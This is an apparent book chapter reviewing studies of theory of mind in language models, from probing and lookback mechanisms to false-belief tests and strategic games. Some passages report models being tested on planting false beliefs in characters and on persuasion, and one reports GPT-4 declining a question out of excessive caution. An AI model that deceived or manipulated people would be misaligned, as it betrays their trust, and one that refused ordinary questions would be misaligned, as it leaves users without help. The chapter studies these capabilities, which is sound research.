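In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network without giving it a theory of choice. The network received recordings of simple artificial agents moving around a small grid and learned to predict what each agent would do next from a few of its earlier journeys and its current one so far. Some of the agents could see only the squares near them. In a version of Sally's test, the researchers moved an object while it was out of an agent's sight. The network predicted that the agent would carry on towards the old place, although nobody had programmed it with the idea that agents have beliefs.

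However, it had learned from many journeys in a single kind of tiny world. In 2021, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues made animations based on experiments with infants, including Woodward's test of whether a hand is reaching for a toy or for a place. Networks that had learned to predict the animated agents mostly failed these tests. The following year, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did well on most of the same tasks with an inverse-planning program. They had built in the assumption that agents pursue goals efficiently, which the networks would have had to learn.

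### Why predicting text rewards guessing at the writer

Language models learn from text written by many different people. In 2022, Jacob Andreas argued that the task of predicting the next word rewards a model for inferring the writers' beliefs and aims, even though the task doesn't explicitly mention them. What each person wrote next depended on what they believed and what they were trying to do, so a model that works these out from the earlier words will predict the later ones better.

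Suppose half the people posting about tonight's last bus know that it has been cancelled. Those who know mention a taxi 80% of the time, and the others 10% of the time. If a model ignores this difference, the best probability it can give "taxi" is 45%. But suppose people who know are also nine times as likely to begin a post by mentioning the notice at the stop. The writer of a post that begins this way is then 90% likely to know, and the best prediction for "taxi" rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%.

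Keller and Eisenmann (2026) argue in *Understanding Large Language Models* that critics who think such a simple training objective can produce only memorised patterns are relying on misconceptions about optimisation. The bus example supports them to the extent that good prediction can depend on facts about the writer, but it doesn't show that a model learns those facts. A network could instead learn that posts mentioning a notice often mention a taxi, without representing what anybody knows. Only a case where the two methods predict different things can distinguish them, as happened with inverse planning and the rule about the last step. Andreas also argues that the beliefs a model represents are those of the writer of a particular passage, so they needn't be the model's own or stay the same from one document to the next.

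After this training in prediction, called pre-training, developers usually train a model on examples of instructions and good answers, and then on people's preferences. In the classic method, raters compare two answers, A and B, and a second network learns to give each answer a score, *r*, such that:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

An answer that scores one point higher than the other should be chosen 73% of the time, the same figure as for the coffee lover, because the same rule of choice applies. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Some skip the scoring network and train the language model directly on the pairs of answers.

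Comparisons between two replies show which one a reader prefers, information a model doesn't get from only predicting the replies people wrote in a forum thread. But choices between answers, like trips to a shop, depend on what people believe as well as what they want. If raters choose a confident answer because they didn't notice it was wrong, the scores will record their mistake as a preference.

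### How far text alone goes

If people learn about beliefs partly from language, a system trained only on language should learn some of what they know about beliefs. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* by giving people and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, new written stories like Sally's. They concluded that exposure to language may explain part of how people learn to reason about beliefs, but not all.

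OpenAI has since withdrawn that version of GPT-3, so Trott, Taylor and colleagues repeated the test on 41 publicly downloadable models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026). In half the stories the character sees somebody move the object, and in the other half she doesn't. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places as the last word of the story. In 14 of the 41 models, these probabilities depended reliably on what the character had seen. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time, about the same as GPT-3, while people did so about 83% of the time.

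They also tested whether a model's probabilities could fully account for people's answers. For all 41 models, knowing what the character had seen still helped predict people's answers after the model's probabilities were taken into account. This shows a limit on what these models learned from text, but text may contain more than they learned. Larger models did better on the whole, and even the largest in the study were small compared with the leading systems of 2026.

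The stories end either with the character looking for the object ("John looks for the book in the…") or with a statement of belief ("John thinks the book is in the…"). Both people and models were more likely to choose the old place after "thinks" than after "looks for". A speaker who says John thinks something could have said he knows it, so "thinks" suggests that he may be wrong. In the same way, "blue" suggested the square when the speaker had a better word for the circle. The size of the effect in people was within the range found in the models, so language statistics could in principle explain it.

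### Following a model through training

OLMo 2 is a family of models whose makers have published the training text along with copies of the models saved at many points in training. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used them to follow the same 192 stories through training, after checking that the stories weren't in the training text. One model passed 80% on a test of grammar after 0.05% of its training, but did better than chance on false beliefs only after 12.5%. (The paper calls this about 25 times longer, though the percentages imply 250.)

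By the end of pre-training, the larger models relied too heavily on the word "thinks" as a hint. The table shows how often the models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters chose the right place.

| Did the character see the move? | Last sentence | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | "goes to get the book from the…" | 54% | 83% |
| No | "thinks the book is in the…" | 94% | 98% |
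| Yes | "goes to get the book from the…" | 90% | 75% |
| Yes | "thinks the book is in the…" | 19% | 35% |

The last row should be the easiest, since the character watched the move and knows as much as the reader. But after "thinks", both models usually attribute a false belief to her. Anyone who had tested them only on false beliefs with "thinks" would have concluded that their understanding was almost perfect.

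*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family trained on at most about a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, so a model apparently needs both size and a large amount of training text. Models generally learned to report plain facts about a story, such as who moved the shovel, before they did well on false beliefs.

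Rivière and colleagues also asked about the character who had moved the object and therefore always knew where it was. The 13-billion-parameter model's answers still changed depending on whether the other character had seen the move. A person who kept a separate record for each character wouldn't make this mistake. The error suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise stories in which somebody has missed something, without always tracking which character missed it.

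The same models can be compared before and after the later stages of training. Rivière and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter model improved markedly on the false-belief stories without "thinks", and Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that smaller models gained most on false beliefs from instruction and preference training. But the 32-billion-parameter model became clearly worse at true beliefs. Across 17 models from six families, those with instruction training did better than those without it on false beliefs without "thinks", while those with further training in step-by-step reasoning did worse. The test may understate the ability of the reasoning-trained models, because it scored the very next word, before the models could reason.

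None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference training as well as the experiments with preschoolers isolated the effect of sentences with "said", because each training stage adds new text as well as a new method. The comparisons also don't show which part of the original text the models learned about belief from. OLMo 2's training text didn't include the test stories, but it may well have included the story of Sally and Anne. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that testing their explanation would require pre-training models on selected text without such stories.

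### Reading beliefs inside a network

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a character believes a certain statement. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in some form. But van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) warn in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that a powerful enough probe may learn to solve the task itself, and that the model may not use the information the probe finds.

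In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on language models' internal activity to predict whether a statement about a story was true and whether a character would believe it. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk, with or without Noor seeing. The statement describes what the jug contains. In Mistral-7B, a small model, probes on many parts of the network predicted well whether the statement was true. Only probes on a small group of parts in the middle layers predicted the character's belief with more than 80% accuracy, and most did no better than chance.

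The researchers then pushed the model's activations in particular directions while it answered questions. The most obvious direction, the one the probe had used to read Noor's belief, made almost no difference to the answers. A direction that marked a statement as something Noor believed but that was false in reality had a large effect.

| Push applied | Mistral-7B, false beliefs | Mistral-7B, both versions | DeepSeek-7B, false beliefs | DeepSeek-7B, both versions |
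|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 31% | 47% | 37% |
| Random direction | 33% | 32% | 49% | 40% |
| Noor's belief | 30% | 29% | 50% | 42% |
| True for Noor, false in reality | 66% | 58% | 74% | 38% |

"Both versions" means that the model was right both when Noor saw the swap and when she didn't, which is the better test. Mistral improved by that measure. DeepSeek did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, and ended up no better than with a random push. The push mainly made it more likely to say that people were mistaken. In Mistral, the same direction also improved answers about what characters would do, but by less.

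The "thinks" effect shows that a direction in a model's activations can change answers about belief without representing anyone's belief. Kouwenhoven and colleagues took the average difference between a model's activations for stories with and without "thinks" and added it to the activations for stories that lacked the word. The model then answered questions about false beliefs better and questions about true beliefs worse. Subtracting the difference from the activations for true-belief stories improved the answers. This direction corresponds to the word "thinks" and its usual associations. The researchers also suggest checking whether it disrupts answers to plain questions of fact.

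### Tracing the steps to an answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tried to reconstruct the whole procedure a language model uses to track beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The researchers ask Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, what Carla believes is in her container, and its answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so Carla comes first and her drink is tea.

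The researchers ran the model on both stories, then copied the activations at the end of the second prompt into the same place in the first. When they copied from layers after the 56th, the model output "tea", so those layers already held the answer itself. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it output "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Those layers must have held a position, something like "the first drink", which is Carla's tea in the second story but Bob's beer in the first.

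Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model labels characters, containers and drinks by order of mention, and stores the character's and container's labels alongside the drink. When the question mentions a character and container, the model looks back for the place where their labels match. It retrieves the drink's label from there, then uses a second lookback to turn that label into a word. As the researchers predicted, swapping the stored labels of the two drinks made the model name the wrong drink.

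A third lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." If Bob can't see Carla, the model should answer "unknown" when asked which drink he thinks she has. When the researchers replaced the activations for "cannot observe" with those for "can observe", the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing the activations for the sentence about seeing was enough in the early layers, and replacing those for the question was enough in the late layers. In the layers between, they had to replace both, as one would expect if the model was matching the two.

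These experiments are better evidence than a readout, because the researchers predicted surprising answers and got them. The model wasn't just associating Carla with coffee. But much of the procedure isn't specific to beliefs, since "What did Carla pour?" would need the same lookup. The third lookback is closer to theory of mind, but the story states outright who can see whom, and a character who can't see lacks knowledge rather than holding a false belief. The researchers did find signs of the same mechanism in the set of stories that includes Noor's. They used only questions that the model answered correctly, so the results don't explain its failures.

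*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines failures on questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. The researchers wrote stories in which each step in the chain of beliefs depended on a different event, then blocked two models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, from using each paragraph in turn. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that settled the full chain typically made the correct answer more than 100,000 times less likely, while hiding paragraphs that settled only part of the chain had little effect.

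Many wrong answers were correct answers to a shorter question, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. They made up 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's on chains of four people. For these errors, hiding the paragraph that answered the shorter question had a large effect and hiding the paragraph the model should have used had almost none, so the models had relied on evidence about the wrong person's view.

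You and colleagues also swapped activations between questions that differed in one name. The information about that name went to the end of the question without passing through the other names. A model that first worked out Carol's belief, then Ben's belief about hers, might have shown a different pattern, though the researchers don't rule out that the models form such beliefs somewhere. When the models only had to record who had witnessed what, and an ordinary program followed the chain of beliefs, accuracy on questions without shortcuts rose from about 10% to 58% for Gemma and 31% for Qwen. So following the chain was a large part of the difficulty, although many of the remaining errors came from faulty records. Both models had their step-by-step reasoning switched off.

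### Whether a machine has anything to simulate with

If people understand one another by simulation, reusing their own wants and decisions, a language model seems to have nothing to reuse, because it has no home to go to and no body that gets tired or hungry. Van Duijn and colleagues agree that it is hard to imagine what simulation would consist of in such a system.

On theory-based accounts, an observer who applies general principles doesn't need to share the other person's wants, so someone who can't stand coffee can still see why a neighbour walks to the far shop for it. The principles and much of the detail are available in text. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that *Little Red Riding Hood* depends on a girl who doesn't know that the wolf has taken her grandmother's place, and that children's stories, novels and film scripts are full of such situations.

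Evidence from the homesigners in Nicaragua also weakens the objection. They had needs and decisions of their own that they could use to simulate other people, but they still failed tests of false belief, so being able to draw on such experience is evidently not enough.

Experience may still supply things that people seldom write down. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2025 study by Pi and colleagues in which models failed to infer that someone looking at a transparent bag would know what was in it. Many of these errors disappeared when the researchers explained what transparency meant for the person looking, so text could fill this gap, but only after somebody had noticed it.

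Language models may also do something like simulation, since they can continue a text as a particular character would. Van Duijn and colleagues compare this with a person adopting someone else's point of view. A simulation theorist could answer that the model reuses the decisions of the people who wrote its training text. That may be true, but doing so can still produce good predictions. The experiments inside networks don't show whether a model applies principles or plays a character, because it would need to keep track of who had seen what in either case.

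The objection is stronger if it concerns caring about people and not just understanding them. A system could correctly predict that a guest wants a lift without caring about him, and preference training would still reward it for offering one.

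## What tests of belief reasoning in language models show

The experiments that trace a network's steps often start from questions the model answers correctly. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how often language models answer questions about beliefs correctly, and how much a correct answer proves.

### The popcorn in the chocolate bag

That year the psychologist Michal Kosinski released a study, published in final form in 2024, in which he tested eleven language models on two kinds of false-belief story. In one kind, somebody moves an object while a character is away, as Anne does. In the other, a character called Sam finds a bag of popcorn that she can't see into, and reads its label, which says "chocolate". A model that follows the story should predict that Sam will find popcorn when she opens the bag but will believe until then that it holds chocolate. Each of the 40 tasks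 had eight versions of its story, including some in which the character knew the truth, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task.

GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes this result as comparable to that of six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone intending it, or the tests don't measure it. If they don't, the conclusions of decades of research on children are also in doubt.

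Tomer Ullman replied within weeks by altering the stories. In one version the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the label. It also gave wrong answers when Sam couldn't read and when she had filled the bag herself. Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a good average score. Natalie Shapira and colleagues later found similar failures in a wider set of models.

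Both sides assumed that people would cope with the altered stories. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that people also made more mistakes on them than on the originals. The models still did significantly worse than people, so the difficulty of the altered stories explains only part of the models' failures. Developers have since replaced all of these models several times, so the dispute can't settle what current models can do, but it still matters for what it revealed about the tests.

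### Matching the answer or matching the method

Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, think the two sides were mostly answering different questions. A model can be credited with theory of mind for giving the answers people give (behaviour-matching) or for reaching them by the same kind of process (computation-matching). Kosinski's result meets the first standard on his stories. The altered stories were meant to test the second, because a model that works out what Sam can see should answer correctly whether the bag is paper or transparent plastic. Both sides could be right, because a model could meet one standard and not the other.

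They compare this with asking whether a machine has learned to multiply. Suppose a program stores a table of every product up to 12 × 12. It can answer 7 × 8 but not 13 × 17. If its maker adds 13 × 17 = 221 to the table, the program will get that question right but still be unable to multiply. Anyone who tested it only on questions from the table would wrongly conclude that it can multiply.

Hu and colleagues favour computation-matching, partly because nobody could list every situation in which people use theory of mind. They recommend tests that change the situation but keep the principle. In one such test, AGENT, a model might learn from films of a figure crossing a bridge to avoid walking round a pit, and then be tested on whether it expects the figure to go through a hole in a wall to avoid walking round the wall.

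Computation-matching is harder to apply to beliefs than to multiplication because psychologists agree on how people multiply but not on how they infer what others believe. Inverse planning, simulation and the use of visible cues are all candidates, and people may rely on each at different times. A model that doesn't use inverse planning might therefore still reason as people do. Behaviour-matching is also useful. Hu and colleagues accept that if a model's mistakes could harm somebody, its developers may want it to answer correctly however complicated the situation, whatever process it uses.

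### Right or wrong for the wrong reasons

A score can mislead researchers whichever standard they choose. It can overstate a model's ability if the test, or something very like it, was in the training text, which is called contamination. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem, "training away", in which a researcher publishes a story that a model fails, the developer updates the model, and the model then passes. This may be real progress, or the model may have only memorized one more case. Outsiders can't tell which if the company keeps changing the model and allows access only through its servers, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that anyone can download and that stay fixed.

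A model can also succeed by using a cue that has nothing to do with belief. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there.

Scores can also be too low. Many of the errors with transparent bags, for example, disappeared once Pi and colleagues explained transparency to the models. As models improve, researchers have to write longer and stranger stories to make them fail, and these stories test how well models handle long texts, unfamiliar words and physical reasoning as well as theory of mind.

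The wording of a test can also mislead readers. Hu and colleagues imagine a version in which the bag is transparent and the story adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is in it. Someone watching Sam would learn nothing from this detail, but a reader expects a writer to have a reason for mentioning it, as Grice's maxims suggest, and may conclude that Sam has only the label to go by.

Strachan's study tested GPT-4 on stories in which somebody made a tactless remark. GPT-4 often didn't answer whether the speaker had known the remark would hurt, on the grounds that the story didn't state this. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, it chose correctly. The original question had made excessive caution look like a failure to understand.

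Hu and colleagues recommend adding control questions for each extra demand a test makes and giving the same items to people. Many of the newer tests still don't include human participants.

### Writing down who believes what

Asking where Sally will look tests only one belief of one character. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list the beliefs of everyone in a story. In their example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box but be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob didn't see her move the ball, so he should assume that she also thinks it is in the box.

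The test has 895 short stories. In one part, models list the facts and beliefs that matter in each story, and they score high out of 100 only if they find most of the items on a reference list and add few others. In the other part, they are given the reference list and label each item, for example as true or false, or as private or shared. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at listing, with 61.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at labelling, with 86% correct. All the models did better at listing what had happened than what each character believed. None got more than 75% right when labelling who had access to a piece of information.

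Models ranked differently when they listed characters' beliefs than when they answered ordinary questions about the same stories. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, came second of nine at listing beliefs but last at answering questions. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but listed an absent character as knowing what had happened. So, as Hu and colleagues feared, a model can answer correctly without a correct record of who knows what.

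The scores themselves mean less than the differences between tasks. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, and its lists scored only 72.9 against human ones for 21 stories, so 100 isn't a realistic target. Scores also depended on which model judged whether two beliefs matched. When Llama 3.3 replaced GPT-5 as judge, every score rose by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking hardly changed. The main comparison is between models, so it is unclear how a person would do. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025 and have successors.

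In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) tested language models on beliefs that change. The models read conversations and chose among four answers to each question, so guessing would get 25% right. In one conversation, Alex wants to book an anniversary dinner and assumes that the restaurant takes same-day bookings, until the manager explains that it needs 24 hours' notice.

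| Question | Average of six models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| When did Alex's belief change? | 67.5% | 77.8% |
| What does Alex believe now? | 63.9% | 71.3% |
| What does one person wrongly believe about the other? | 44.7% | 59.2% |
| What did Alex believe before? | 27.7% | 40.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B answered 12% of the questions about earlier beliefs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Presumably it often chose the new belief when that was among the options, much as three-year-olds misreport their own earlier belief in the egg-carton task.

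Nguyen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a memory problem, in which new information interferes with old. That would be an unusual kind of forgetting, because the whole conversation was still in the model's input. Language models wrote the conversations and checked the questions, and no people took the test, so some of the earlier beliefs may be hard for anyone to recover. The six models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama 3, were small or already old, so the results can't be extended to the leading models of 2026.

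### Knowing what someone believes and using it

In 2024 Yuling Gu and colleagues used a set of very short stories, called SimpleToM, to test whether language models can both identify what a person is aware of and use that to predict and judge the person's actions. In one story, the crisps in a can have gone mouldy, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the till. The researchers asked whether Mary was aware of the mould, whether she would pay or report it, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

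GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that people like Mary didn't know. But it correctly predicted what they would do only 49.5% of the time, about chance, and judged their behaviour correctly only 15.3% of the time. The last figure is so low that the model must have been judging Mary by what it had read rather than what she knew, since paying for mouldy crisps is foolish only for someone who knows about the mould. Prompting the model with its first answer and an instruction to consider Mary's state of mind raised accuracy to 93.5% for predictions and 94.7% for judgements. This suggests it could infer her ignorance but didn't use that inference unprompted. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4o and may not have the same gap.

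In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed Sally's story by asking models to give a character a belief. The models could move objects and send people in and out of rooms. To make Liam wrongly believe that the kettle is in the kitchen, for instance, a model could let him see it there, send him out and then move it. Harder tasks involved up to three such goals at once, or what one person thinks another believes. The 600 tasks were set in places such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people did fifteen each by dragging pictures around a screen.

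The researchers also turned every task into an ordinary story with questions, so we can compare how models answer with how they act. The table gives the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered all the questions | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

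GPT-5 was the only model that did better than people at producing false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than people, and two older Claude models almost never succeeded.

Of these four models, GPT-5 scored lowest at answering questions and by far the highest at acting. It got a question wrong on 102 tasks, but still completed 74 of them when it could act. A test made up only of questions would therefore not have shown its advantage in acting. Slater and colleagues can't explain this, but suggest that models trained to carry out tasks may cope better with a problem presented as a series of actions.

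The tasks were easier than real deception because the characters went wherever the model sent them and never grew suspicious. The human baseline is also unusual, because people had to pass two simple tasks to take part and used a different interface from the models. GPT-5's success rate varied more across settings than people's did, which would be surprising if success depended only on tracking who had seen what. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

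Persuasion can be harder, because a persuader may first have to find out what the other person wants. In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues tested this with a game called MindGames, in which players tried to change someone's choice by revealing facts in a chat. People did 11% better than o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, but o1-preview did better when players already knew the other person's preferences. Moore and colleagues suggest that people knew to ask about preferences, while the model often didn't ask. This is the opposite of GPT-4o's difficulty with Mary, because o1-preview could use information about someone's mind but was poor at getting it.

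### Choosing the same word

People sometimes have to act on what someone else knows without being able to talk to them. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that two people who have been separated can often still meet, because some place stands out to both of them. Researchers now call such a choice a Schelling point. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *Beyond Sally-Anne*. Two copies of a model play, for example, a tailor and a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they succeed if they pick the same one.

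| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It belongs to both jobs |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | Scalpel | The surgeon can't allow for a tailor, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It belongs to neither job |

Each of 14 models played 90 games, using ten sets of words. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time when one or both players knew the other's job. When neither did, it struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models chose the expected word in only 20–30% of games when just one player knew the other's job. Typically, the better-informed player didn't account for what the other didn't know. When neither player knew the other's job, most models picked the word that went with their own.

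Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the other models, but its lead is hard to interpret. It wrote the scenarios, so the associations between jobs and words were its own. It also judged the other models' reasoning, and the researchers haven't yet formally checked those judgements against people's. It was the only leading model tested, and the others were small or medium-sized.

Rocca and colleagues haven't yet tested people either, so nobody knows whether people would choose the expected words. "Bicycle" is doubtful, because a tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list can guess that the other player is a surgeon and might choose "stitches" instead. The tailor would then fail the test because of thinking harder about who the other player was likely to be.

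### Playing against someone who adapts

In a repeated game, unlike in a story, the other party responds to what the model does. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two such games. In one, the inspection game, a worker chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The worker does better by working if the employer inspects and by shirking otherwise. The people and the models played the worker for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that adapted to the worker's choices and took into account how its own choices would change what the worker expected.

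In some runs, the researchers had the model predict the employer's choice before making its own. The payoffs in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Player | Rounds spent working | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 47% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 40% | 0.50 |

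Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4.1 with predictions earned reliably more or less than people. All the other models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, earned less than people.

Asking for a prediction helped every model the researchers tried it on, but apparently not because the predictions were good. DeepSeek's were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance, yet both models earned more. Without the extra step, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked in almost every round, which an adaptive employer can easily exploit. The request may have helped mainly by making them shirk less consistently.

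Sohail and colleagues also asked which of several mathematical models best described each player's choices. The best one for both people and GPT-5 was a model in which players consider how their own moves will change what the employer does. This is evidence that GPT-5's choices followed the pattern such reasoning would produce, but concluding that GPT-5 reasoned this way would be the model-model fallacy. The mathematical model also underestimated how often GPT-5 would change its choice, predicting 43% of rounds when the actual figure was 53%.

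The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters in place of the usual names so that the models couldn't rely on habits learned from text. The opponents were three programs, the simplest of which didn't reason about the other player's thinking, while the other two reasoned one and two steps deeper. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and it did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. Judging by the pattern of choices, GPT-5 tended to think one step further than whichever opponent it faced, but people clearly did so only against the simplest.

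The conditions favoured GPT-5. It had a written record of the last ten rounds and no time limit, while people had no record and only three seconds for each choice. People might adjust their reasoning much better with the same help. The researchers ran the models between August and October 2025, and GPT-5 was the newest of them.

### Winning without tracking beliefs

A player can win by noticing that an opponent has made the same choice three times in a row, without knowing what the opponent expects. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, therefore measured playing, predicting and tracking beliefs separately. They used a two-option game of hide-and-seek in which the seeker wins a point by matching the hider's choice and the hider wins one by avoiding it. The opponents were again programs, so the researchers knew how likely each was to choose either option and, for those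 that reasoned about the other player, what they expected that player to do.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on good moves from earlier games. In one version of the training, its average score as seeker in a 50-round match against a sophisticated opponent rose from −13.5 to +2.3, while its average as hider improved from −14.4 to −1.2. A second version also improved in both roles, but its estimates of the opponent's next move were typically off by about 36 percentage points, while answering "50%" every time would have been off by only about 23. So the model had learned to play better without learning to predict its opponent well. The prediction test covered only six matches, but it supports the suspicion that DeepSeek's higher payoffs in the inspection game didn't come from understanding the employer.

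The researchers also tested GPT-5.4, a newer model than any in the inspection game. Given the exact rules by which the opponent updated its beliefs, the model made almost perfect forecasts 96% of the time. Without the rules, it had to work out the opponent's beliefs from past moves, and its answers were typically off by about 16 percentage points, compared with about 11 if it had answered "50%" every time. Asking it to state the opponent's belief before predicting a move didn't reliably improve the prediction.

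When the researchers told GPT-5.4 what its opponent believed, it made the best available decision 96% of the time, up from 67%, although this comparison covered only 54 decisions. Xie and colleagues conclude that using a correct belief is easier for the model than inferring one. Moore and colleagues found the same with o1-preview.

That doesn't contradict GPT-5's success at rock-paper-scissors, since a player can respond well to a pattern of moves without being able to report the belief behind it. The test is also demanding. An opponent's expectations stayed fairly close to 50%, so an answer of "50%" was hard to beat, and the test compared answers with the program's actual beliefs, which people might find just as hard to infer. A single sentence in Mary's story establishes that she doesn't know about the mould, whereas in hide-and-seek the only evidence of the opponent's belief is a long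 series of choices between two options, and the model's own moves keep changing that belief.

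## Whether language models grasp what the people they talk to need

People who ask a language model for help usually want it to understand them. But a fluent and suitable reply doesn't show that the model has worked out anything about the person asking, because the same reply may suit nearly everyone who sends that message. For example, most people who ask whether there is a bus after eleven probably want to get home. A model that has learned only this will suggest a taxi even to a man who is waiting for his sister to arrive by bus. A better test keeps the message the same, changes the person or the situation, and checks whether the reply changes to suit.

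### One question, several meanings

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) builds such a test from 300 everyday questions. In one item, a timid guest asks a host sitting by an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The model has to choose among five interpretations, and the right one is that the guest wants the host to close the window. In other situations the same words could be an offer to turn on the heating or a plain question.

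On the 400 hardest items, twelve language models scored between 45% and 67%, while people averaged 88%. The best model was o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step. It beat GPT-4o, which was not trained this way, by five percentage points, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 beat its non-reasoning counterpart by two. But R1 scored slightly lower than that counterpart when both had to explain their answers, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o. The advantage of reasoning models is therefore small and comes mostly from o3.

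The gap between models and people is also smaller than these scores suggest. The researchers kept only items on which at least four out of five people agreed, so the human average could hardly have been below 80%. They chose the hard items partly because people had disagreed with GPT-4o, which wrote the situations. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o scored about 82%.

Models often inferred hostility where people saw none. In one situation, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Models also gave too much weight to single details, such as a parent's sheepish expression. Instructions on how to interpret speakers raised the score of the smallest model, GPT-5-nano, from 41% to 73% on the full set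 but hardly affected the larger models. GPT-5-nano could evidently reach many right answers that it missed without the instructions.

In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 indirect messages of the sort people send to chatbots. They had models answer each one with and without a note saying whether the writer wanted information, wanted guidance or was expressing a feeling. For example, someone who writes "I don't know how to start this assignment" probably wants guidance. People rated the replies written with the note as more relevant and better, though the differences for each kind of message were at most 0.4 points on a five-point scale. In a follow-up, 29 other people compared ten pairs of replies and chose the one written with the note 68% of the time, but the researchers had picked those pairs from ones with large differences in ratings.

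Hota and Jokinen caution that the note stated the writer's intention, so the experiment doesn't show that the models could have inferred it. When the models had to classify the messages themselves, GPT-4o chose the same answer as most people on 26 of the 30, and GPT-3.5 on only 10, the number expected from guessing among three options. Newer models have replaced both.

### Learning that one speaker is unreliable

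An inference that works for most speakers can be wrong for a particular one. If the stranded driver finds the garage shut, he might reasonably trust the passer-by's hints less next time. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models learn that the usual inference doesn't work for a given speaker.

In their game, two speakers called Pia and Lisa give instructions for building with coloured blocks. Each gives 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a colour or a number. If Pia asks for a stack of three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" beside it, she means two blue ones. She leaves out a detail only when the builder can infer it in this way. Lisa leaves out details just as often, but the obvious inference is wrong for 8 of her 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the builder sees what the speaker wanted.

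In the first experiment, models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Ratings for Lisa's incomplete instructions were lower than for Pia's by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, about 0.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. None lost confidence in Lisa's complete instructions. GPT-5.1 and Gemini had therefore detected that Lisa's words were reliable but that inferences from what she left out were unreliable.

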